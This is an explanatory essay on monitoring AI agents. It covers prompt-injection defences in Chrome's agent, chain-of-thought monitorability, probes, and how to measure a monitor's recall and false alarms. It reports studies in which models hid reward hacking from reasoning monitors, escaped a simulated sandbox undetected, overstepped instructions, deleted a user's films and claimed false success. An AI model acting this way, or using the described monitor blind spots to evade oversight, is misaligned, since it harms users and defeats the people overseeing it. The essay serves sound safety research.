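Checking an action in advance is most useful when a later review could not repair the harm. If the agent moves the films to the recycle bin, reviewing the transcript that evening is nearly as good as checking beforehand, because the user can still restore the folder. But if the agent deletes them permanently, only the earlier check helps. The request and the agent's reasoning may be identical in both cases, so the monitoring has to depend on the command.

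A rough way to decide whether an action should wait for the monitor is to compare the harm that waiting would prevent with the harm it would cause. The first is the chance that the action is harmful, multiplied by the chance that the monitor would catch it and by the damage that nobody could repair later. The second is the harm from the delay and from the good actions that the monitor would block by mistake. Moving a file to the recycle bin does almost no permanent damage, so even a short delay is hard to justify. Deleting someone's only copy of a film can't be undone, so a few seconds of waiting are justified even if agents rarely make that mistake.

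This also means that a developer can sometimes change the action instead of improving the monitor. If an agent's delete command always moves files to a bin that keeps them for thirty days, a monitor has thirty days to find the mistake. The files still take up disk space during that time, which in this case the deletion was meant to free. Some other actions can't be made reversible, such as sending an email that the recipient then reads.

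Even when an action can be reversed, the review needs to come before the consequences spread. If an agent changes a setting that a hundred other programs rely on, an engineer can change it back in seconds, but the programs may have produced a day's worth of bad data by the time anyone reviews the change.

Shah and colleagues also suggest training agents to check with the user before any action that is both important and irreversible. The user knows that "exports" holds her films, which no monitor could learn from the folder's name. But if the agent asks too often, she will stop reading the questions. A separate check is also still needed because a misaligned agent might not ask at all.

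### What happens after an alert

Stopping an agent is the most drastic response. Shah and colleagues consider it very costly, and think that even an alert raised with high confidence should usually lead to an audit instead, except where speed is critical. Auditors would look for signs that the model is seriously misaligned, and the developer could shut the model down if they found them. Audits are also expensive, so false alarms have to be rare at this stage.

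Replacing the suspicious action takes fewer resources. The developer can get the replacement from a more trusted AI system, or have the same agent propose several actions and carry out the least suspicious one. In the disk-space case, four out of five proposals might be to clear the cache or ask the user about the videos, and the system would choose one of those. If all five were to delete the videos, the developer would have reason to look more closely at the agent.

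Often the safest replacement is to do nothing. The disk stays full for another day and no one is harmed. But Shah and colleagues point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. If a self-driving car is heading for a wall, blocking the system that steers it leaves the car moving, so something else has to take over. A simpler and more trusted system may not be able to handle a situation that a more capable agent has created. Shah and colleagues suggest regular drills in which the backup takes control, partly because an agent that plans to do harm later has a reason to make itself indispensable.

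Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon seems to cover both detecting and blocking, because the only subsection under "AI Control" is titled "Monitoring and Prevention". The subsection must be short, since it starts on page 10 and the next section starts on page 11. The heading doesn't specify which agents Google DeepMind monitors, or whether it checks their actions before or after they happen.

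### How Chrome checks its agent

Google has published more detail about a Chrome agent that can visit websites and do tasks such as shopping for its user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the checks on this agent. They are product safeguards outside the Frontier Safety Framework, and are meant mainly to protect users from prompt injection, whether or not the model has reached any of the framework's levels.

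One Gemini model plans the agent's next step. It has to read web pages to do so, which exposes it to any instructions that someone has planted there. Before the browser carries out each proposed action, a separate model built with Gemini, the User Alignment Critic, checks only whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If the user wants a T-shirt, the critic should approve adding one to the basket but veto sending the user's address to an unrelated site. A veto comes with feedback so that the planner can try something else, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user.

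The critic receives only metadata describing the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so instructions planted in that content can't reach it directly. Parker acknowledges that this gives the critic less context, but argues that its job is also simpler because it only has to approve or reject the action.

That works well against an action unrelated to the user's goal, but it would work less well against an overeager agent. If a similar critic checked the disk-space agent, its input would show that the user wanted more space and that the agent proposed to delete a forty-gigabyte folder. Deleting the folder does serve that goal, so the critic might well approve. To find the problem, it would need more information about the folder's contents, which the metadata might not include.

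Chrome has other defences for such cases. The agent needs the user's confirmation before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and before it signs in with a saved password. Chrome identifies sensitive sites from a fixed list, so this check doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent is supposed to pause and ask for permission or let the user complete the step. Parker writes only that it "will try to" do this, presumably because software has to recognise when a click will buy something and will sometimes get that wrong.

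Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task, and another classifier scans each page for prompt injection. This classifier can stop the agent from acting on a page it judges to be an attack. It runs while the planner is deciding what to do, so it adds no delay if it finishes before the planner does.

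## Whether an agent's written reasoning can be relied on

Chrome's critic judges each action from a short description, but most monitoring of agents uses more evidence. According to *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026), AI laboratories monitor their models mainly by reading the chain of thought along with the actions. Google's framework also gives chain-of-thought monitoring as its example of a safeguard for high-risk internal use. How much such a monitor can catch depends on what the agent writes down, which may not include everything that led to its action.

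### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

An agent's reasoning can reveal its purpose before it acts. In the disk-space case, the delete command looks the same whether the agent has misjudged a folder of films or is deleting recordings that show it skipped checks. If the agent first writes that the recordings would show what it had done, a monitor can tell the two apart and stop the command.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) quotes equally plain statements that models wrote in earlier experiments, including "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The remark about the website identifies a prompt injection that an investigator would otherwise have to find by searching everything the agent had read.

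*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, compared monitors that read a model's reasoning with monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. Those that read the reasoning were far more effective at catching reward hacking, in which a model games the score instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise.

A model may write down an intention to cheat because developers usually train reasoning models by scoring only the final answer. A model that admitted in its answer that it had cheated would lose reward, so training removes such admissions from answers. An admission in the reasoning doesn't reduce the reward, so it can remain after training.

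### Why hard tasks may need written steps

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one word or part of a word at a time. For each word, information passes through a fixed number of layers. Later layers can send their results back to earlier ones only through the word the model writes, which it reads when producing the next. If a calculation has too many successive steps for the layers, the model therefore has to pass intermediate results through the text, much as a person needs paper for long division.

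Korbak and colleagues expect the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of a company, to need long planning of this kind. Some of the plan should then appear in the model's written reasoning, where a monitor can find it. People can usually understand this reasoning because models learn to write from human language.

They leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. Deleting the family films took one command, and as developers give agents more access, more of the serious harms may need no plan.

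On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning from habit. A monitor can catch some misbehaviour by reading it, but a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weak evidence of safety on these tasks, because the model could have done the relevant thinking without writing it down.

### Why the text can leave out what mattered

A model that has to write something to solve a task still may not write down what drove its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on a difficult medical diagnosis task, using small open models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families. They compared how often a model reached the right diagnosis with and without one fact about the patient, such as their sex.

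Suppose a model is right 50 per cent of the time with the fact and 40 per cent without it. The fact must then have influenced at least 20 per cent of the correct answers, or 10 of every 50. In general, if *p*₁ is the success rate with the fact and *p*₀ the rate without it, the minimum share of correct answers influenced is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁. Bürger and colleagues then asked an AI judge how often the reasoning mentioned the influence. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the answer without the reasoning.

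Among correct answers that needed written reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent, and one clinical fact influenced at least 24 per cent. The models almost never mentioned either influence. This method measures how often a fact influenced a set of answers but can't identify which ones, so it would not help a reviewer with a single transcript.

This is probably because a model needs the written reasoning for only part of its task. For example, it might have to write out a conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, while the patient's sex affects the diagnosis in a single step that it never writes down. Bürger and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning becomes reliable when whatever a monitor is looking for also requires many consecutive steps of thought. They note that earlier experiments found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability when the reasoning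 was demonstrably necessary.

The percentages come from small models doing harmless tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a Gemini agent leaves something out. The distinction probably applies to Gemini agents too. An agent planning a long act of sabotage would need to reason about it, but an agent advising on a research decision might slightly favour one option without the bias ever appearing in its long, sensible chain of thought. Google's threat models include sabotage of decisions as well as code, and a monitor of written reasoning is probably less effective against sabotage of decisions.

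However, a monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model's thinking. *Monitoring Monitorability*, another OpenAI paper, defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The disk-space agent's reasoning might not explain why it chose the folder "exports", but the monitor can still raise an alarm if the reasoning shows that the agent never opened the videos.

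### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper to persuade developers to protect monitorability before they lost it. Eleven of the 41 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, one of three senior authors. Others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, universities and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They wrote as individuals, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

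Their main worry is that readable reasoning is partly a by-product of current training methods. If developers do much more training that rewards only correct answers, the text could drift from ordinary English, since nothing in that training rewards clarity. Rewarding the reasoning directly, for being short or inoffensive, could make it a worse guide to how the model reached its decision. Even training on the answers alone might change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. A new type of model might also do long chains of reasoning in its internal numbers without needing to write them down.

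The paper recommends that developers build tests of monitorability, publish the results when they release a model, and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy models. If a model's reasoning became less informative during training, for example, the developer might go back to an earlier version.

Korbak and colleagues think some ways of training a model's reasoning could plausibly make the model much safer, and they would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They decline to recommend showing the reasoning to users. Showing it would let users report problems, but it might also push companies to train the reasoning to look good.

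They also warn that monitoring could create a false sense of safety. Future models may do more of their reasoning without text, and a model with information about the monitor might stop writing out its reasoning or disguise it. They therefore recommend using monitoring alongside other safeguards. I would give this warning more weight now than when they wrote it, given how models have changed since.

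### How informative current models' reasoning is

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes an easy-to-run test of legibility (whether a reader can follow the written reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Any capable language model can score both from a standard prompt.

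Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. The model's reasoning on a set of hard science questions averaged about 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The average fell to about 3.5 after they trained it to reason more briefly, which makes it cheaper to run. A high score shows that a reader could reach the answer from the written reasoning, but not that the model reached it the same way. The diagnosis models, for example, could have scored well while omitting the influence of the patient's sex from their reasoning.

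An average monitorability score can also miss a narrow loss of information. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's study of the effects of accidentally scoring some models' reasoning. The review describes a hypothetical model that learns to stop mentioning misaligned goals but otherwise reasons as before. Its monitorability score would stay the same, even though the monitor would have lost the most important information. OpenAI's staff may have read enough transcripts to rule this out, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

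Google's newest models still seem to reason fairly openly. Anwar and colleagues, citing Google DeepMind's own report, write that Gemini 4 Argon generally puts its reasoning into words. Some models, including Argon, can shape their written reasoning when asked to, so they could reason less openly than they usually do.

Other evidence suggests that models rely less on written reasoning than they used to. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though not by design (Mills 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected monitoring to keep getting harder.

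AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested had only solved problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. Planning sabotage in an unfamiliar computer system is quite different from solving a mathematics problem, so the result doesn't show that Astra could do 40 minutes of such planning without writing it down. It does weaken the assumption that any hard task will leave a written trace. In the study itself, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

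### What happened when training acted on the reasoning

Google DeepMind has tested one of the dangers that Korbak and colleagues described. Its Gemini 4 Argon report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning, based on an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

During the run, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while hacking-related words in its reasoning became 61 per cent less common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

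This would mislead a monitor. Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks in a batch at the start, and the number of hacks then rose by 26 per cent, as the features associated with them did. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 hacks at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end, so the number it left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. A developer who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would think that hacking had fallen by a tenth, when it had risen by 26 per cent.

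Google DeepMind also looked at a comparable run in which the scorer could not see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout. This comparison makes the result much more convincing, because without it, the model might have mentioned hacking less as training went on regardless of what the scorer saw. Google DeepMind takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

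An agent can learn to leave a trick out of its written reasoning without planning to deceive anyone. If a scorer gives lower marks when the reasoning mentions a trick, training makes such mentions rarer, but it makes the trick itself rarer only if the scorer can also detect it in the solution. *CoT Monitoring* had reported a similar pattern in 2025. A little training against a monitor of the reasoning improved the agents, but after too much, they still hacked at a significant rate and hid their intent.

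Together, the two results give developers a good reason to keep scorers from seeing the reasoning during training. One small run can't show how much pressure it takes to cause the effect, or how large the effect would be in a production model, which goes through far more training of many kinds. The run also concerned reward hacking, and a model might be more or less open about other misbehaviour. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so a monitor reading that reasoning would still have been quite useful, though less so than before.

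Developers may be able to restore some of the lost monitorability. Anwar and colleagues trained models to write reasoning that reveals more about the answer that follows. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought and rewarded the model when an answer was more probable after its own chain of thought than it was, on average, after the others. The model received no reward if its reasoning could have led equally well to any of the sampled answers. In GPT-OSS-120B, this recovered 56 per cent of the monitorability lost on the science questions while keeping 80 per cent of the savings from shorter reasoning. The training did not use a monitor, so the model could not learn to satisfy a particular one. Whether the gains would last through further training is unknown.

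### Judging the actions alone

If the reasoning is uninformative, a monitor can still read the agent's commands and their results. That would be enough to catch the deletion of the films, but it works less well when a harmful action looks like ordinary work. If an agent puts a subtle fault in a program, the monitor may not be able to tell from the code alone whether the fault was deliberate, and if it misses the fault, it has no other evidence of it.

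*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared monitors that read a model's reasoning with monitors that saw only its final output. The models it tested pass information through the same layers repeatedly, which lets them do more computation before writing each word. The monitors that saw only the output did much worse. In several examples, a model's final answer became shorter with more loops and no longer explained how a cue in the question had affected it, although the reasoning still did. These were small models answering questions, and an agent's long record of commands gives a monitor more to work with than a brief answer does.

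AISI's tests are closer to real agent work. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict their access, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The rise could reflect greater skill at escaping as well as poorer detection. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests that action monitoring works best when an agent has to do a lot to cause harm.

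### Reading the model's internal activity

A developer can also look for warning signs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained on labelled examples to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that precedes an unsafe answer. A probe could work even if the model writes nothing about its intentions.

Anwar and colleagues tested a simple probe on a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The probe predicted whether the model's answer to a possibly harmful request would be safe when the model was only partway through its reasoning. On three benchmarks, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe answers) was between 68.5 and 74.1 per cent. The better of two AI monitors reading the text scored between 63.8 and 68.1 per cent, and guessing would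 score 50. The probe and the text monitors all improved after the training to make reasoning more informative, so the two methods may complement each other.

These results are encouraging for probes, but an error rate of about a quarter or more is too high for a developer to rely on a probe alone when deciding whether an agent may act. The test also involved answers to harmful requests, where labelled examples are plentiful. Real cases of an agent concealing sabotage are rare, so a developer would have to train a probe on invented ones, and real cases might not produce the same pattern. Further training can change a model's internal activity, so the developer would need to recheck the probe on each new version.

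A probe's score is also harder to review. If a monitor flags a sentence in which the agent admits to skipping its checks, a person can read the sentence and judge it. A high score from a probe comes with no explanation, so the reviewer can only look more closely at the transcript. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought it would take further breakthroughs to turn research on models' internal workings into reliable tools for overseeing agents. In December 2026, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) still described many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

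## How to measure whether a monitor catches unsafe actions

A developer who wants to rely on a monitor needs to know how much of the agents' work it reads, how many unsafe actions it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Google DeepMind's measures are coverage, recall and time to response, according to Shah and Flynn. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) adds targets of about 99 per cent coverage and a response within 24 hours for agents whose potential harm is high enough. Neither publication gives a measured value for any of the three. Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor of its own, which give some idea of what to expect.

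### The five measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coverage | tasks the monitor reads ÷ all tasks |
| Recall | unsafe tasks it flags ÷ unsafe tasks it reads |
| False-positive rate | harmless tasks it flags ÷ harmless tasks it reads |
| Precision | unsafe tasks it flags ÷ all tasks it flags |
| Time to response | time when someone investigates − time of the flag |

Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the number of unsafe tasks the monitor flagged. Recall is that number as a share of all the unsafe tasks the monitor read, and it matters most to someone like the woman who lost her films. Precision is the same number as a share of all the alerts, which matters most to whoever has to open them.

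Some researchers report the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI monitors, scores them on both the miss rate and the false-positive rate. A monitor can get a miss rate of zero by flagging everything, or a false-positive rate of zero by flagging nothing.

Time to response can understate the delay between an unsafe action and the response to it, because it is measured from when the monitor flags the action. If an agent deletes the films at 9 a.m., the monitor flags the transcript at midnight and an engineer opens the alert at 1 a.m., the time to response is one hour, even though the films were deleted 16 hours earlier. Unsafe tasks that the monitor misses have no response time, so they don't affect the average.

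### A worked example

In this invented example, a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are unsafe. The monitor checks every task. It flags 90 per cent of the unsafe tasks (its recall) and 1 per cent of the safe ones (its false-positive rate).

The monitor catches 90 of the 100 unsafe tasks. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless ones, producing 9,999 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alerts that are about unsafe tasks, is therefore 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9 per cent.

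This monitor is actually quite good at telling the tasks apart, since it is 90 times as likely to flag an unsafe task as a harmless one. The trouble is that harmless tasks are 9,999 times as common. If *b* is the share of tasks that are unsafe, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate, *f*. Cutting *f* to 0.1 per cent leaves about 1,000 false alarms and raises precision to about 8 per cent. Perfect recall at the original false-positive rate would only raise precision from 0.9 to 1 per cent. For at least half the alerts to be genuine, the monitor would have to raise no more than 90 false alarms in a million tasks.

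If the monitor covers only 80 per cent of the tasks, and the 100 unsafe tasks are spread evenly, it checks 80 of them and, with 90 per cent recall, catches 72. The share it catches overall is coverage multiplied by recall. Precision stays the same, so nobody reading the alerts would notice that some unsafe tasks were never checked.

The unsafe tasks may not be spread evenly, though. The unread fifth might be work with a new tool that no one has connected to the monitor yet, and agents may well make more mistakes with such a tool. If half of the unsafe tasks were in that fifth, the monitor would catch only 45. A coverage figure is more useful if the developer also says which tasks the monitor doesn't read.

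Precision measured in a test can be badly misleading if unsafe tasks are more common in the test than in real use. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways of detecting false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't. The best detector flagged 10 per cent of the transcripts and found 72 per cent of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained a false success. If only 1 in 10,000 had contained one, about 1 in 750 of the same detector's flags would have been correct.

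The same test shows why recall should be reported with a flag rate or a false-positive rate. When the strongest AI judge also flagged 10 per cent of the transcripts, it found only 13 per cent of the false successes. Even a judge this weak could have high recall if it flagged nearly every transcript.

### What fewer false alarms cost

Anthropic's monitor checks the actions of Claude Code, a coding agent, before they run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor's two stages. First, a quick filter, instructed to block when in doubt, checks each action that simpler rules have not already allowed. If the filter flags an action, the monitor evaluates it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

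The filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and let through 6.6 per cent of a set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With the second stage added, the monitor blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but let through 17 per cent of the overreaching ones. Anthropic accepted the additional misses in order to reduce false alarms.

That trade is sensible for a product whose users would otherwise turn the checks off. It would be worse for an agent that maintains a company's security systems, where Anthropic advises against using the monitor in place of careful human review. Even at these rates, only about 2 per cent of flagged actions would be unsafe if 1 in 10,000 of all actions were unsafe.

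Anthropic's rates are per action, so they can't be compared directly with rates per task. If the monitor checks 40 actions in a harmless task, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent and independent false alarms, it has a 1 − 0.996⁴⁰ chance, or about 15 per cent, of blocking at least one action. Anthropic limits the disruption from false alarms by letting the agent try another approach after a block.

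Accepting more false alarms sometimes raises recall only a little. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors on failures unlike those they had learned to recognise. A small guard model caught 34 per cent of them at a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, 39 per cent at 1 per cent and 44 per cent at 2 per cent. Adding a detector for statistically unusual text raised recall at the 2 per cent rate to 56 per cent, but made much less difference at the lowest rate. These were small models, and a stronger monitor would probably do better, but a developer would need to test it on unfamiliar failures to find out how much better.

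### Why recall is the hardest figure to know

False alarms are easy to count because someone opens the alert and finds nothing wrong. A missed case produces no alert. The user may discover a loss later, but a subtle fault in a program may go unnoticed. The developer therefore knows how many unsafe tasks the monitor caught, but not how many there were.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged tasks works when misses are common. In the invented example, however, only 10 of the 989,911 unflagged tasks are unsafe, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 transcripts to expect to find one. The developer could focus on tasks that scored just below the alert threshold, but that would not find the unsafe tasks that scored far below it.

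Developers estimate recall, the share of unsafe actions a monitor catches, mostly by planting actions they already know are unsafe. Phuong and colleagues propose instructing a model similar to the agent to misbehave in a sandbox that resembles Google DeepMind's own working environment, and adding tests on real traffic. Planted cases are easy to produce in large numbers and can include disasters that have never happened, but they may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

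An agent following an instruction to steal data, for example, has a clearly harmful purpose, which may show in its reasoning and commands. The agent that deleted the films was trying to help. A monitor could be very good at catching the first kind of case and bad at catching the second.

Anthropic's results are consistent with this. Its monitor missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of a system, but 17 per cent of 52 real cases of overreach. The two sets also differ in the type of misbehaviour, so realism may not explain the whole gap. But Anthropic's explanation of the misses suggests that realism matters. In most of the misses it examined, the monitor had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. Vague remarks that could pass for permission are common in real conversations but may be absent from synthetic cases.

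The real cases are also biased, because they include only overreach that a person or a system had already noticed. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If unnoticed overreach is harder for the monitor to recognise, its true miss rate is above 17 per cent.

Planted cases can also be harder than real ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Improvements to the monitor cut its miss rate on these attacks from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the monitor's weaknesses.

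The more informative part of that test was a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The improved monitor caught about half of the attacks in this set that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Because a developer can raise the score on cases it has studied, progress on hidden cases is better evidence that the monitor has improved in general, at least for attacks of the kind that Apollo thought of.

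Any single recall figure is also an average over different kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of careless deletions and 40 per cent of subtle faults in code. A test with equal numbers of each would give a recall of about 68 per cent. In real use, recall would be about 90 per cent if nine out of ten cases were careless deletions, and about 46 per cent if nine out of ten were subtle faults. Reporting recall separately for each kind of misbehaviour avoids this problem, but each figure is then based on fewer cases.

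### How much a small test can show

If a monitor catches 45 of 50 planted cases, the best estimate of its recall is 90 per cent, but another 50 cases of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 79 to 96 per cent. In the invented example, a recall of 79 per cent would mean 21 missed tasks, and 96 per cent would mean 4.

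A monitor that catches all 50 unsafe actions in a test could still have a miss rate of nearly 6 per cent. If its true miss rate were 6 per cent, it would catch all 50 about one time in twenty, because 0.94⁵⁰ is about 0.045. In general, *n* cases without a miss rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only miss rates above about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1 case in 100 therefore takes about 300 cases without a miss.

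A miss rate of 17 per cent on Anthropic's 52 real cases means about nine misses, and the interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 1,000 synthetic cases give a much narrower interval, about 4 to 7 per cent. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The false-positive rate is known more precisely than either miss rate, at between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent, because Anthropic measured it on 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says it has few real cases because, for each one, Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it.

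These intervals assume that the cases are independent. A developer learns much less from fifty versions of the same deletion, with different folder names, than from fifty different mistakes. The intervals also account only for chance. A million planted cases would give a tiny interval, but it would still describe recall on planted cases, which may differ from recall in real use.

### When a second monitor helps

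If one monitor misses 10 per cent of unsafe tasks, one remedy is to add a second and raise an alert whenever either flags a task. If the second monitor also has a recall of 90 per cent, and its misses are independent of the first one's, it catches 90 per cent of the tasks the first missed, bringing their combined recall to 99 per cent.

If both monitors have trouble with the same tasks, the gain is smaller. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models make a mistake together. Applied to monitors with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, whose misses have a correlation of *ρ*, it is

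share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

With two miss rates of 10 per cent, this comes to 1 per cent plus 9 per cent multiplied by *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that the monitors miss tasks independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same tasks. The two middle values in the table are correlations measured between AI models on other tasks.

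| Correlation of misses | Missed by both, out of 100 | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.26 | 3.3 | 96.7% |
| 0.39 | 4.5 | 95.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% |

Even a correlation of 0.39 more than quadruples the number of unsafe tasks that get past both monitors. The second monitor is still worth having because it catches more than half of the unsafe tasks that the first one misses, but it also adds false alarms. If each monitor flagged 1 per cent of harmless tasks and their false positives were independent, together they would flag nearly 2 per cent.

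The best way to measure combined recall is to run both monitors on the same planted cases and count the cases that both miss. The test needs to be large because joint misses are rare. If both monitors miss the same 4.5 per cent of cases, a test of 50 cases would still show no joint misses about one time in ten.

Comparing two monitors' alerts in real use will underestimate the number of unsafe tasks if the monitors tend to miss the same ones. If each monitor catches 90 of 100 unsafe tasks and their errors are independent, they would both catch 81 of them, and the estimated total would be 90 × 90 ÷ 81, or 100. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.39, they would both catch about 84.5, and the same calculation would give 96. The developer would conclude that each monitor had a recall of 94 per cent, when it was really 90. Gorbett and colleagues point out that such methods usually assume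 independent errors, an assumption that fails when models share mistakes.

They also offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each label both claims true, both models have made a mistake. A developer might similarly ask monitors, in separate questions, whether the user had authorised a deletion and whether she had not. But this check only finds contradictions. Two monitors that consistently classify the deletion as authorised would pass even if it was not, and developers would most want to use consistent monitors.

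### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that AI models share mistakes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models answering questions or judging short texts, so it is less clear how strongly two monitors' misses correlate when both read agents' transcripts.

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli calculated the number of independent judges equivalent to the panel as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* their average correlation. The result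 was 2.2, so the nine models together provided about as much information as two independent judges. By the same formula, a panel of any size with the same average correlation would provide no more information than about 2.6 independent judges.

Some of those errors may come from sentences that people also disagreed about. But Kohli accounted for differences in difficulty and found that they explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

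Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87 per cent. These figures suggest that models err for shared reasons. However, they cover only cases where both models were wrong, so they can't be used in the formula for joint misses, which depends on how often two monitors are wrong on the same task.

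Similar training is a likely cause of the errors that monitors share. Developers train models on much of the same internet text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's output. If little of that text describes a certain kind of sabotage, several monitors may fail to recognise it. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more on wrong answers.

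They also found that more accurate models agreed with each other more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report the same trend and warn of shared blind spots when AI oversees AI. Better monitors should still miss fewer cases in total, but if they increasingly miss the same ones, adding a second monitor helps less.

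Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. This matters when a developer uses one of its models to watch another. A Gemini monitor might be too ready to accept a Gemini agent's mistaken belief about a folder, because it would have made the same mistake.

Evidence is mixed on whether buying the second monitor from another company reduces shared errors. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' set-ups, which read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and in another set-up it rose slightly. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language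 Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, found that errors were strongly correlated, but no more so within families than between them. A developer would probably gain more by choosing a second monitor for its accuracy than for which company made it.

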